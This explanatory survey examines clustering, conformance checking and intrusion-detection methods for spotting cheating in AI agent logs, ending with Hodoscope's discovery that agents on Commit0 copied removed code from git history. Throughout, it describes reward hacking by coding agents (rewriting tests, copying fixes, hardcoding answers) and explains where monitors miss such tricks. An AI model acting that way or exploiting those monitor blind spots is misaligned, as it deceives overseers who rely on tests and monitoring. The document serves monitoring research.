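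Song and colleagues tried this on 619 gynaecological cancer patients at the AMC hospital in Amsterdam. Hospital experts could not understand the model of the whole log, which had 3,574 events. Using activity counts alone, the program found 11 clusters. The largest that Song and colleagues describe held 352 patients and only 11 activities, and its model was fairly simple. The experts recognised that another hospital had diagnosed and referred most of these patients. The researchers chose this combination of distance measure and algorithm after trying several, so another hospital's log might not give such a clear result on the first attempt.

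Activity counts ignore order. Bose and van der Aalst (2009) tried to fix this in *Context Aware Trace Clustering*, starting from edit distance. Basic edit distance weights every edit equally, so replacing "start a simple repair" with "start a complex repair" adds as much distance as replacing "test the repair" with "archive the case", though the first pair of activities is obviously more alike.

Their method learns the costs from the log. It looks at how often two activities, a and b, occur between the same two neighbours, and computes

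score(a, b) = log₂(observed frequency / frequency expected by chance)

If two activities share neighbours four times as often as expected by chance, their score is 2, and substituting one for the other carries a small penalty. A negative score makes the penalty large. In a tutorial log of 1,104 telephone repairs, the two kinds of repair scored 5, while testing and archiving scored −11.

Bose and van der Aalst then divided the log into five clusters in four ways. They measured the fitness of each resulting model, which is how much of the recorded behaviour the model can reproduce.

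| Measure of similarity | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Counts of activities | 0.87 |
| Edit distance, equal costs | 0.88 |
| Sequences of three activities | 0.92 |
| Edit distance, learned costs | 0.96 |

Edit distance with equal costs was hardly better than counting, partly because repeated loops make similar traces look far apart. Short sequences gave more than half of the improvement and are much simpler than learned costs. The log was tidy, though, with only 12 activities.

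Learned costs could also hide cheating in an agent log. An honest coding agent might read a file, edit the program and run the tests, while a cheating agent reads a file, edits the tests and runs them. Both edits come between the same two actions, so the method would probably treat them as interchangeable and put the two runs in the same cluster.

De Weerdt, vanden Broucke and colleagues (2013), in *Active Trace Clustering for Improved Process Discovery*, changed the goal from grouping similar traces, in the hope that a good model would fit them, to grouping traces that one good model can describe. As Lu, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Trace Clustering on Very Large Event Data in Healthcare*, the algorithm starts a cluster with some traces and adds others that fit the cluster's model. It then either spreads the leftover traces over the clusters or puts them in a "garbage" cluster.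 A security reviewer might well start with the garbage cluster, as with the points HDBSCAN labels as noise.

*Model-driven Stochastic Trace Clustering* (2025) points out that many methods still optimise general similarity, which need not produce better or more readable models. Monitoring has a similar problem, because clustering for similarity or for good models need not separate honest runs from dishonest ones.

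### Checking a run against an expected order

Process mining also has a more direct way to find deviations, called conformance checking, which compares each trace with a model of how the work should go. Suppose a coding agent should read, edit, test and submit code, but one agent submits without testing. The program lines up the agent's steps with the model's and leaves a gap wherever a step in one has no match in the other, which here is the missing test.

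| Expected | Read | Edit | Test | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Read | Edit | – | Submit |

The alignment has one gap. If nothing had matched, it would have had 4 + 3 = 7 gaps, so the fitness score is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The alignment is usually more useful to a reviewer than the score because it shows which step is missing.

Clustering doesn't need an expected order of steps, but without one it can't identify a step as missing. If 30 of 100 agents submit without testing, their runs may form a cluster, but a reviewer still has to notice that the test is missing. If all 100 skip the test, the reviewer has no tested runs to compare them with, whereas a conformance check would flag all 100.

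However, conformance checking covers only what someone put into the process model. An agent that reads the code, rewrites the test file, runs the tests and submits gets a perfect score of 1, unless the model distinguishes edits to tests from other edits. The method is therefore good at catching known shortcuts but not new ones.

### Finding rare cases in a large log

Song and colleagues, like Bose and van der Aalst, judged their clusters by the quality of the resulting models, so their results don't show whether a fraudulent or careless case would stand out. *Machine Learning in Business Process Management* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2024) lists anomaly detection as a separate approach from process mining.

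Lu and colleagues worked on a task closer to monitoring. They looked for three small groups of patients in five years of records from the VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, which cover 328,256 patients and more than 15.5 million events. Their method does use labels, in the form of 30 example patients that medical experts supplied for each group in each year. The program finds sequences of activities that are common among some of the examples, counts how many of them appear in every other patient's trace, and sets a cut-off automatically.

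The F1 score in the table combines precision with recall (another name for the true positive rate) and runs from 0 to 1.

| Group | Cases in the 2017 log | Share of all cases | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 140 | 0.11% | 0.70 |
| Diabetes | 1,521 | 1.18% | 0.90 |
| Head or neck tumour | 1,050 | 0.82% | 0.64 |

If precision and recall for the kidney group were both 0.7, the program would find 98 of the 140 patients and raise 42 false alarms among more than 128,000 cases. That would be a very good result for a reviewer of agent logs.

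But Lu and colleagues made the task easier by attaching the diagnosis code to each activity, so a blood test for chronic kidney failure was a different activity from the same test for diabetes. An agent log has no comparable code for "cheating". The 30 examples also made up more than a fifth of the kidney group in 2017, and the researchers do not appear to have excluded them when counting the patients found. The result shows that rare groups can be recovered from a few examples in a well-annotated log, but it is not evidence that clustering would find them with no examples.

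Lu and colleagues turned to examples because they doubted that similarity alone would group patients treated for the same purpose. Such patients may have no treatment steps in common, so a measure of similarity gives no basis for grouping them. Cheating by AI agents presents much the same problem. One agent rewrites a test, another copies the official fix from the project's history, and a third writes code that returns the listed answers. A reviewer would call all three reward hacking, but the actions are so different that, at best, each trick would form its own cluster.

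### Where clustering stops helping

Song and colleagues also describe a less successful cluster of 113 hospital patients, whose model was as complex as the model of the whole log. These patients had arrived without a diagnosis and needed more varied tests. The experts could tell what kind of patients they were, but the model was still hard to read.

The difference between the two clusters illustrates a general limit of clustering. It can separate fairly regular routes that are mixed in one log, but it helps much less when each case is itself irregular, because a group of irregular cases is still irregular. The hospital patients had fewer than six events each on average, whereas the command-line coding agents in *Failure as a Process* took about 35 steps. An agent looking for a bug may read, guess, test and backtrack many times, so much of the variety is likely to be within individual runs.

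When no precise model can explain whole traces, Tax (2019), in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data*, looks for "local process models", which each describe a frequent fragment of behaviour. He applied such techniques to logs from smart homes, where nobody prescribes the order of daily activities. For agents, a fragment such as "a test fails, the agent edits the test, the test passes" might be easier to find and interpret than a cluster of whole runs. But a search for frequent fragments would miss a trick that agents seldom use.

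Results also depend on how raw events become activities. De Leoni and Dundar (2019), in *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, studied the log of a Dutch website for job seekers. It had 335,655 events in 2,624 traces, or about 128 per trace, and a model of the raw events was unreadable. De Leoni and Dundar split each trace into sessions wherever the gap between two events reached a chosen length. With a limit of 5, for example, events at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13 become two sessions, split between 4 and 10. They then clustered the sessions, named each cluster and replaced every session with its cluster's name. The resulting log was much simpler, and they could draw a readable model from it.

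Splitting logs at long gaps in activity suits website visitors, who come and go. An agent works more or less continuously, and a long gap may only mean that a test suite is slow. Agent logs would need some other boundary, such as a change of goal, which is harder to detect automatically.

Splitting an activity can matter as much as merging several. Tax's method uses the time of day to divide "eating" into breakfast, lunch and dinner, without anyone labelling the meals. A similar method might divide a coding agent's "edit file" action into editing the program and editing its tests, perhaps using a text embedding, since the time of day wouldn't help.

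Experts can find even good clusters hard to justify. De Koninck, Nelissen and colleagues (2021), in *Expert-driven Trace Clustering with Instance-level Constraints*, let experts correct the program by naming pairs of traces that must be in the same cluster ("must-link") and pairs that must not ("cannot-link"). In one version, the program sets the distance between must-link traces to zero, and the distance between cannot-link traces to the largest distance in the data multiplied by half the number of traces. It also infers further constraints from the ones experts give. For example, if A must be with B, and B cannot be with C, then A cannot be with C.

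On two real logs, De Koninck and colleagues found that the constraints made the clusters easier to justify without much loss of quality. But badly chosen constraints can make clusters worse. A reviewer of agent logs could use the same technique to separate a run that rewrote a test from one that fixed the program. That reviewer has already recognised the cheating, so the constraint is effectively a small label. It may help find more runs of the same kind, but it doesn't directly help find tricks that nobody has noticed.

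### What carries over to agents

Process mining usually starts from a fixed list of activities, but an agent can write almost any command. An agent's legitimate sequences of steps also vary more than those of a phone repair. Two recent systems handle these problems differently.

*Semantic Feature Analysis*, from researchers at IBM, adapts methods for discovering process models. Its program builds a workflow graph from repeated runs of an agent. It treats calls to the language model as the same activity if they share a system prompt, the standing instructions for one part of the agent, so nobody has to name the activities by hand. It then looks for differences in wording between each part's outputs in successful and unsuccessful runs, and adds corrective instructions to that part's prompt.

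This works best for agents made of several parts with separate prompts. The agents for three of the four benchmarks in the study had two or four such parts. A coding agent with one system prompt would presumably appear as a single box in the graph, which wouldn't show how its actions differ.

The researchers tested whether the new instructions made the agent better at following instructions, answering questions, finding evidence for claims and doing research with web search. Averaged over these benchmarks and three budgets, its scores were 12.4 percentage points higher than the unmodified agent's. But every reported experiment used the benchmark's own pass or fail marks. The researchers did not test the system's other mode, in which someone picks the desirable cluster instead, or repeat the analysis on a fresh sample of runs to see whether the same differences would appear.

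Relying on pass marks would be a serious problem if agents cheated, because the system steers an agent towards whatever successful runs have in common. If many of those runs passed by rewriting tests, it could recommend rewriting tests. The researchers also acknowledge that comparing good and bad runs can't reveal a defect present in every run. They added a separate check for outputs that are uniform across runs, and a monitor that relies on comparing good and bad runs would need a similar check.

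Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt conformance checking instead. Their system does not require a complete expected order. It checks separate rules, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", and leaves the agent free to do anything the rules don't mention. That suits agents better than a flow chart, because a few rules can hold across many legitimate paths. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

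compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

If an agent breaks one rule of weight 2 and the weights of all the rules add up to 10, its compliance is 0.8. The system can score finished runs or block an action before it happens. It can't block every violation in advance, because some, such as a missing citation, can't be detected until the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The correct procedures took between 2 and 50 tool calls. Every model did worst on the order of its tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.87 against 0.74, but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. A monitor that checks only final answers would miss most of these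 failures to follow procedure.

Breaking these rules is not necessarily misbehaviour, though. In some cases the model made calls together that the procedure required one after another, which may be harmless. Such a rule would raise many alarms for a reviewer looking for sabotage. The tools were also artificial. They had names like "tool_a" and performed simple arithmetic, and the program derived the rules from known correct runs. In real use, experts would have to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study how well experts would do this.

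In another of their experiments, which is closer to ordinary agent work, models had to find functions and classes in 16 Python projects. A rule required every file name, identifier or number in the answer to appear in something a tool had returned. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers met the rule. The models were also less accurate on less popular projects, which suggests that they were answering from memory, though popular projects may differ in other ways.

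Shaked and Nagisetty's clusters in *OmicsBench* showed similar behavior, with agents answering without opening the data. Nobody had written a rule against it beforehand. Once a cluster has revealed such behavior, a rule can check every later run for it with little effort, even when it is too rare to form a cluster.

An agent that refuses to answer passes such a rule automatically, because its answer names nothing that needs support. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to use only retrieved evidence, most of the improvement for the larger models came from refusals. A language-model judge accepted 6.4% of answers as supported, while the rule accepted 20.9%. A name can appear in a tool's output without the output supporting what the agent says about it.

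## What has intrusion detection learned from looking for unusual behaviour?

Odd cases get in the way of process miners, who mostly want to understand ordinary work, but security researchers look for them as possible signs of an attack. An intrusion detection system searches records of network traffic, commands or program activity for break-ins and misuse. Researchers have worked on such systems for more than forty years, hoping that attacks will look different from the activity around them. As with agent action logs, there are far too many records to read, nearly all are harmless, and confirmed bad cases are hard to find.

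### Signatures and anomalies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways to detect intrusions. In signature detection, someone decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like, and a program searches for it. In anomaly detection, a program learns what is usual for a particular user or computer and reports whatever departs from it.

A signature for coding agents might be "runs `git log` on a SWE-bench task". Checking for it takes almost no computing power, and a reviewer who gets an alarm immediately knows what it means. But an agent could read the project's history with another command. Widening the signature to any command that touches the history would catch that agent, but it would also flag many agents with good reasons to read it. Axelsson describes the same trade-off for computer attacks. He also notes that in a large test funded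 by the US defence research agency DARPA, the detection rates of signature detectors fell sharply on previously unseen attacks.

Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of known attacks, but it assumes that unusual behaviour is bad. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) calls this assumption flawed and attributes many of the false alarms to it, because harmless events such as a change in a system's configuration also look anomalous. An agent would likewise look anomalous if its developer had just given it a new tool.

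### Short windows of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a method that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. A complete run may contain a sequence of calls that nobody has seen before, but short sequences recur because the program's code stays the same. The method records these short sequences during normal runs, then counts the unfamiliar ones in a new run. This is one-class detection, because someone has to supply runs known to be normal.

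A simplified version uses windows of three calls. Suppose the normal run is open, read, write, close, open, read, close. Sliding a window along it gives five stretches: open–read–write, read–write–close, write–close–open, close–open–read and open–read–close. In a new run, the program doesn't close the first file, so the calls are open, read, write, open, read, close.

| Window in the new run | Seen in the normal run? |
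|---|---|
| open, read, write | Yes |
| read, write, open | No |
| write, open, read | No |
| open, read, close | Yes |

Half the windows are new, and they show where the run went off course.

The actual program stores pairs of calls, not whole windows. For each call, it records which calls have followed one place later, two places later and so on. This makes it a little looser, because it can accept a combination that never occurred as long as each pair in it did. In an example with eight calls, where the program looks three places ahead, changing one call produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

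Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. About 1,500 entries were enough to describe all of these calls, and in the run the researchers plotted, almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then recorded attacks on sendmail and on a printing program, and some other abnormal runs. These are the results for sequences of six calls.

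| Run | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack that uses sendmail to add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail address | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental loop in which two accounts forward mail to each other | 1.8% |

Every attack left some trace, but the accidental loop scored higher than the printing attack, the decode attack and one of the memory attacks. Any threshold low enough to catch every attack would therefore also flag the loop. The researchers did not choose a threshold or try the method on a busy mail server, so there is no false positive rate for these results.

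The method also ignores each call's arguments, such as the file name. Like a plain count of edits, it therefore couldn't tell a rewritten test from a repaired program. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss attacks that consist entirely of normal calls.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent is less predictable than sendmail, because it has no code that fixes what it can do next. In Dar's security logs, the next behaviour was still quite uncertain even when the current one was known. I expect a database of normal windows to keep growing for much longer than 3,000 actions, and an agent that is merely trying something new to trigger alarms often.

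### Clustering network records without labels

Collecting runs known to be clean is tedious. Leonid Portnoy tried to do without them in an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000). He developed the idea with Eleazar Eskin and Salvatore Stolfo in a 2001 paper of the same name, which is probably the early work most similar to clustering agent logs.

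Each record describes one network connection by features such as how long it lasted and how many bytes it carried. The method has four steps:

1. Rescale each feature by its average and spread, so that features with large numbers, such as bytes, don't dominate the distances.
2. Take the connections one at a time. If a connection lies within a fixed distance W of the nearest cluster's centre, put it there. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
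3. Label the largest clusters normal and the rest attacks.
4. Give each new connection the label of its nearest cluster.

Suppose there is only one feature and five connections have the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.4. If W is 1, four of them form a cluster and the 4.0 is in a cluster by itself, so the program labels it an attack. If W is 5, all five are in the same cluster and the program flags nothing. If W is 0.05, every connection gets its own cluster, so cluster size can't distinguish attacks from normal connections.

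Portnoy, Eskin and Stolfo assumed that attacks are rare and that they differ from normal traffic, but either assumption can fail. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection* (2014) gives the example of a flooding attack, which sends so many connections that they are about as common as normal ones. The program would put them in a large cluster and label it normal. An attack that resembles normal traffic, by chance or because the attacker imitates it, will join a normal cluster.

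The rule also labels harmless but uncommon behaviour as an attack. If one customer in a thousand asks a coding agent to work in an obscure programming language, those runs could form a small, distant cluster. If a benchmark leaks its answers and most agents find them, the runs that copy the answers will form the large central cluster, and the rule will label them normal.

Ma, Tran and Sharma (2008), in *A Study on the Feature Selection of Network Traffic for intrusion Detection*, give a different second assumption, that the sample must reflect the network's day-to-day operation. This requirement is important for agents because clusters built from benchmark runs may not suit customers' work.

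Portnoy, Eskin and Stolfo used the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which mixes simulated attacks with simulated normal connections. Their method's first assumption is that attacks are rare, but attacks make up about four-fifths of the full dataset. They therefore removed attacks until only 1–1.5% of their records were bad. Because they made the assumption true by filtering the data, their results are not evidence that it holds elsewhere.

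According to Ma, Tran and Sharma, the method detected 40–55% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.3–2.3%. In 10,000 connections with 100 attacks, it would find 40 to 55 attacks and raise roughly 130 to 230 false alarms, so about 15% to 30% of its alarms would be real. That is respectable for a program that has never seen a labelled attack. A later clustering method detected 94% of attacks in data from the same competition, with a false positive rate just under 4%. On the same 10,000 connections, it would find 94 attacks but raise up to 396 false alarms, so as few as 19% of its alarms could be real.

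These figures probably flatter the methods, because the dataset has well-known faults:

- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated the underlying traffic on a simulated network, using patterns from a US Air Force base and a research institute. Axelsson points out that the laboratory's researchers did not argue that this traffic was typical of other networks.
- About three-quarters of the records are exact copies of others, as Tavallaee and colleagues reported in 2009. Copies make some clusters look much larger than the variety of behaviour in them would justify.
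- For about 70% of the records, Ma, Tran and Sharma found identical values in all the features that describe activity on the computer itself.

Ma, Tran and Sharma also show how much the results depend on how the data is represented. K-means recognised 82.1% of normal connections when all the numerical features were rescaled, but 25.8% when they were left raw. They built the clusters from labelled attacks, so this isn't a result for unsupervised detection, but rescaling would matter there too. Some attacks, such as password guessing, were barely visible in the network features, so changing the clustering algorithm wouldn't have helped.

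Detectors can also pick out suspicious records by density instead of cluster size. Eskin, Portnoy, Stolfo and two others later patented a more general approach. *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework* (Arnold, Eskin and colleagues, 2016) describes it as placing records in a space and looking for points in its sparse regions. HDBSCAN's "noise" label follows the same idea. This approach avoids calling a whole small cluster an attack, but it would still miss a flooding attack, because the attack's records would sit in a dense region.

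### Telling an impostor from the usual user

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, set up one of the fairer tests in the field. They wanted to catch "masqueraders", people who use someone else's account, using only the names of the commands they run. They collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users, chose 50 users as targets, and kept each target's first 5,000 commands as a record of their habits. They then inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands, in blocks of 100, into the targets' later commands. The people running the detectors did not know where these stretches were.

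The simplest method, called uniqueness, looks for commands that the account's owner has not used before, and gives more weight to commands that few other people use. If a command is new to the owner, each use of it adds

(1 − U_k / U) / n

to the block's score, where U_k is the number of users who have used the command, U is the number of all users and n is the number of commands in the block. With 50 users and a block of 100, ten uses of a new command that five people know add 10 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.09. Familiar commands lower the score. The alarm goes off above 0.2319, a threshold that the researchers set from the training data.

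The other five methods look at the order of commands, or at how well a block compresses alongside the owner's earlier commands.

| Method | False alarms | Impostor blocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Transitions between two commands (Bayes one-step Markov) | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Longer sequences (hybrid multistep Markov) | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Matching the last ten commands (Sequence-Match) | 3.7% | 63.2% |
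| Predicting the next command (IPAM) | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The first four methods were set to target a false alarm rate of 1%, but all of them exceeded it, so a threshold set on old runs may not hold on new ones. Their false alarm rates also differed, which makes the rows hard to compare directly. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds, uniqueness did best for false alarm rates between 1% and 5%, although it ignores the order of commands. At a rate of 1%, the best methods missed about 70% of impostor blocks, and at 5% they missed about 30%.

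The test was deliberately hard, since the impostors were ordinary people doing their own work and a real intruder might do something much stranger. The researchers also used only command names, leaving out the arguments to protect privacy. Maxion and Townsend later improved detection by 56% with a different classifier, so command names held more useful information than the original six methods had used.

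Keeping a record of a user's habits up to date proved hard. People change, so a fixed record goes stale, but adding recent commands can let in an impostor's commands. The compression method added only data that had raised no alarm, but this kept narrowing the range of behaviour it treated as normal and lowering its threshold, until it began to flag ordinary variation as an attack. The method worked better when the researchers never updated it. A monitor that keeps relearning "normal" from agent runs it has already passed as harmless could easily develop the same problem.

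### The base-rate problem

Impostors made up 4.74% of the blocks in that experiment. At this base rate, the uniqueness method had a precision of about 58%, which a security team could tolerate. If only one block in 10,000 came from an impostor, the method would have a precision of 0.3% with the same error rates.

Axelsson showed why this happens. Let p be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Among N runs there are pN bad ones, and the detector flags tpN of them. It also flags f(1 − p)N of the harmless ones. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

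precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the false positive rate f dominates the denominator. Suppose 100 of a million agent runs are bad, and a detector catches 90% of those.

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching more of the bad runs barely helps, because a detector that finds all 100 bad runs with a false positive rate of 1% still has a precision of only 1%.

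Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treats every ten records as one event. With a detection rate of 70% and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson thinks most people would not accept half the alarms being false. He bases this on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, who stop trusting a device well before that point.

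He then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors in his review raised at least ten times too many false alarms, though these results came from a single study of two tools. Detectors that learned sequences of system calls did better, and one came close to meeting his requirement. Warrender and colleagues had tested them in 1999 on nine privileged Unix programs. Each of those programs does a narrow job, which presumably made its normal behaviour much easier to learn.

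The choice of unit also affects precision. If each run has 35 actions and the detector scores every action separately, a million runs create 35 million chances for a false alarm. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 3,500 false alarms. If each of the 100 bad runs contained one bad action and the detector caught 90 of them, precision would fall from 47% to about 2.5%.

How serious this problem is for monitoring agents depends on how often they misbehave, which varies a lot between settings. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after the Hugging Face attack. At that base rate, 87% of the alarms from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

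Clustering also reduces the number of runs to review if reviewers read examples from each group instead of investigating every alarm. Suppose the 9,999 false alarms fall into 60 clusters of harmless oddities and the 90 real ones into two. A reviewer who reads five runs from each cluster reads 310 runs, not 10,089. This works only if the bad runs resemble one another and are grouped separately from the harmless ones, which Axelsson's calculation doesn't guarantee. Still, the base rate is a much stronger argument against automatic alarms than against using clusters to choose what to read. Marchette (1999) used clusters in roughly this way in *A Statistical Method for Profiling Network Traffic*, grouping machines with similar activity to filter out what was obviously normal and leaving the rest for closer inspection.

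### Sommer and Paxson's objections

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but network operators used few of them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons why machine learning had worked well for filtering spam and recommending products but poorly for detecting intrusions.

Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training data than at finding something new. A spam filter is trained on huge numbers of both good and bad messages, while an anomaly detector is usually trained only on normal behaviour, so the boundary it draws between normal and abnormal is a guess.

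Errors are also more serious in intrusion detection than in book recommendation. A reader can ignore a bad recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Another problem is what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. A detector can report that a connection is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it. The answer often depends on local rules. For example, file-sharing traffic can look the same whether an office forbids it or uses it routinely.

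Finally, normal network traffic varies much more than people expect. Good test data is also scarce because real traffic contains private information, so researchers kept reusing old simulated datasets. Attackers also adapt to defences, which customers of an online bookshop have little reason to do.

Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning in intrusion detection. They advised researchers to choose a narrow target, find out why a detector works and examine its mistakes closely. They also suggested using machine learning to discover which features matter, and then writing an ordinary detector around them. That is quite similar to using clusters to discover a trick and then writing a rule to catch it.

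Later work answers some of these points. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2021) compared many unsupervised algorithms. They scored no differently on a wide mixture of unknown attacks than on single attacks, so a detector need not be limited to one kind of attack. But attacks were harder to detect when their behaviour was unstable, spread over many machines or never repeated. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, by Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, focuses on systems that must cope with kinds of traffic missing from their training data, the condition that Sommer and Paxson thought researchers had neglected. The paper acknowledges that after four decades these systems still regularly raise false alarms.

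The objection about novelty seems weaker to me than it did in 2010, but the objections about cost and meaning have held up. A better algorithm may place an unusual run further from the others without explaining why it is unusual.

### Elaborate detectors and simple checks

Sommer and Paxson's advice to find out why a detector works has since proved useful for software logs. Many recent detectors use neural networks to learn the normal order of events in a log and flag sequences that break it. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) examined six public log collections that researchers use to test these detectors. They found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events. Simple checks, such as looking for event types that never occur in normal runs, were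 enough to achieve high detection rates.

A high score on those collections is therefore poor evidence that a neural network has learned anything subtle. Order may still be useful, since the test data may just contain easy anomalies. But the uniqueness method, which also ignored order, did best in Schonlau and colleagues' experiment, and order added little when Gill and colleagues predicted whether an agent's run would succeed. Anyone proposing an elaborate detector for agent logs should first report how well a simple one does by listing the commands and files that appear in this run and almost nowhere else.

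### How agent logs differ

Agent logs have a large advantage over network traffic because people can read them. A connection record might show that 4,000 bytes went to an unfamiliar address, while an action log can show that the agent changed the expected answer of a leap-year test. A reviewer who knows the task will see that problem in a minute. This narrows Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap considerably but doesn't close it. For example, the judge that read a `git log` command on SWE-bench mistakenly classified it as routine.

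Developers can also repeat an agent's run, at least in testing, whereas network operators can't rerun a day of activity without the intruder. A developer can give the same task to the same agent 100 times, or to five other agents, and see whether a strange action recurs. This is harder for deployed agents, because the customer's files and the websites the agent visited may have changed by the time anyone looks.

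In other respects, monitoring agents is as hard as detecting intrusions, or harder. Labels are just as scarce. An agent's normal behaviour changes all at once when its developer switches to a new model, whereas the users Schonlau and colleagues studied drifted over weeks or months. An agent also has a far wider range of normal behaviour than sendmail, since it may fix a bug in the morning and plan a trip in the afternoon.

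Impostor detectors had another advantage that agent monitors usually lack. An impostor is a different person from the real user, and their habits, such as a favourite text editor, can give them away even while they do nothing wrong. An agent that cheats in some runs is the same model in all of them, so it will probably name its files and run its tests the same way whether or not it is cheating. The monitor therefore has to find the cheating in the few actions that carry it out.

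## Has clustering found cheating by AI agents?

Clustering has found cheating, though nearly all the evidence comes from coding benchmarks. Taxi's users caught agents straying beyond their assigned targets. The best other examples come from Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. They used it to find one previously unreported kind of cheating and two already known kinds. They also measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed case.

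### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of runs, such as several models on one benchmark, or one model on two versions of a benchmark. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group than in the others, because a particular way of cheating rarely appears equally often in every group. Some models may not have learned it, or only one benchmark may have the loophole.

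The program splits every trajectory into single actions. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, reads each action with its result and writes one short line about what the agent did and another about its likely reason. For a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in the Django web framework, a good first line is "Read a range of lines from a source file". The instructions forbid the names of libraries, files and functions, so the same action in another project should get nearly the same summary. They also require the model to describe failed actions as failures. Zhong and colleagues tuned these instructions on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating.

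An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE, which has much the same purpose as UMAP, reduces these to a position on a flat map. Large groups could dominate the layout, so the program temporarily repeats actions from smaller groups while it draws the map.

Next, the program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. It places a small smooth bump on every point and adds the bumps together, so the surface is high where there are many points. Each group's surface has the same total volume regardless of how many actions the group has. For group g at point p, the density difference is

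Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_g′(p)

where f is a group's density, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers all groups except g. In other words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the others.

Here are two invented regions of equal size on such a map, so that shares of actions can stand in for densities.

| Region | Target group | Average of the others | Difference |
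|---|---|---|---|
| Reading old versions of the code | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9 points |
| Running tests | 20% | 19.5% | 0.5 points |

Reading old versions scores almost four times as high as running tests, although the target group runs tests ten times as often as it reads old versions. But because the method subtracts rates instead of dividing them, a common, ordinary action can still outrank a rare trick. If the target group spent 20% of its actions on tests and the others 15%, the difference would be 5 points, and the test region would rank first. Dividing would favour reading old versions, at 20 to 1, but it would also give an enormous score to any single odd action that no other group took.

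The reviewer sees the map with the distinctive regions in red and can click on any point to read the original action. Hodoscope can also put the actions in a reading order. It starts with the action in the most distinctive spot, and after that it picks the action with the highest

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the density difference. After the reviewer has read one `git log` command, another with a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A different kind of action with a weight of 0.3 and a distance of 2 scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it comes next. The reviewer therefore sees varied behaviour instead of twenty copies of the same command.

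Hodoscope's clusters are patches that a reviewer notices on the map, not the output of a clustering algorithm. This avoids having to choose a number of clusters or a minimum cluster size, but the reviewer has to decide where each pattern begins and ends.

Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 on one log of 11,855 actions. At that rate, a million actions would cost about $3,000.

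### The leak in Commit0

Commit0 tests whether an agent can write a software library from scratch. The full benchmark has 54 Python libraries (*Commit0*, 2024). Its makers removed the core code from each one, and the agent gets a specification, the unit tests and a set of files to fill in.

Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to the runs of 15 models on this benchmark. A patch of git-history commands stood out on the map for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. The reviewers read a few and saw that the agent was searching the project's earlier versions for the code that the benchmark had removed and copying it back.

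The runs came from OpenHands, which makes coding agents and publishes a ranking of models. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the set-up had copied each project with its whole history, so agents could retrieve the original code with one command. To fix this, OpenHands switched to copies without the earlier history and ran the models again.

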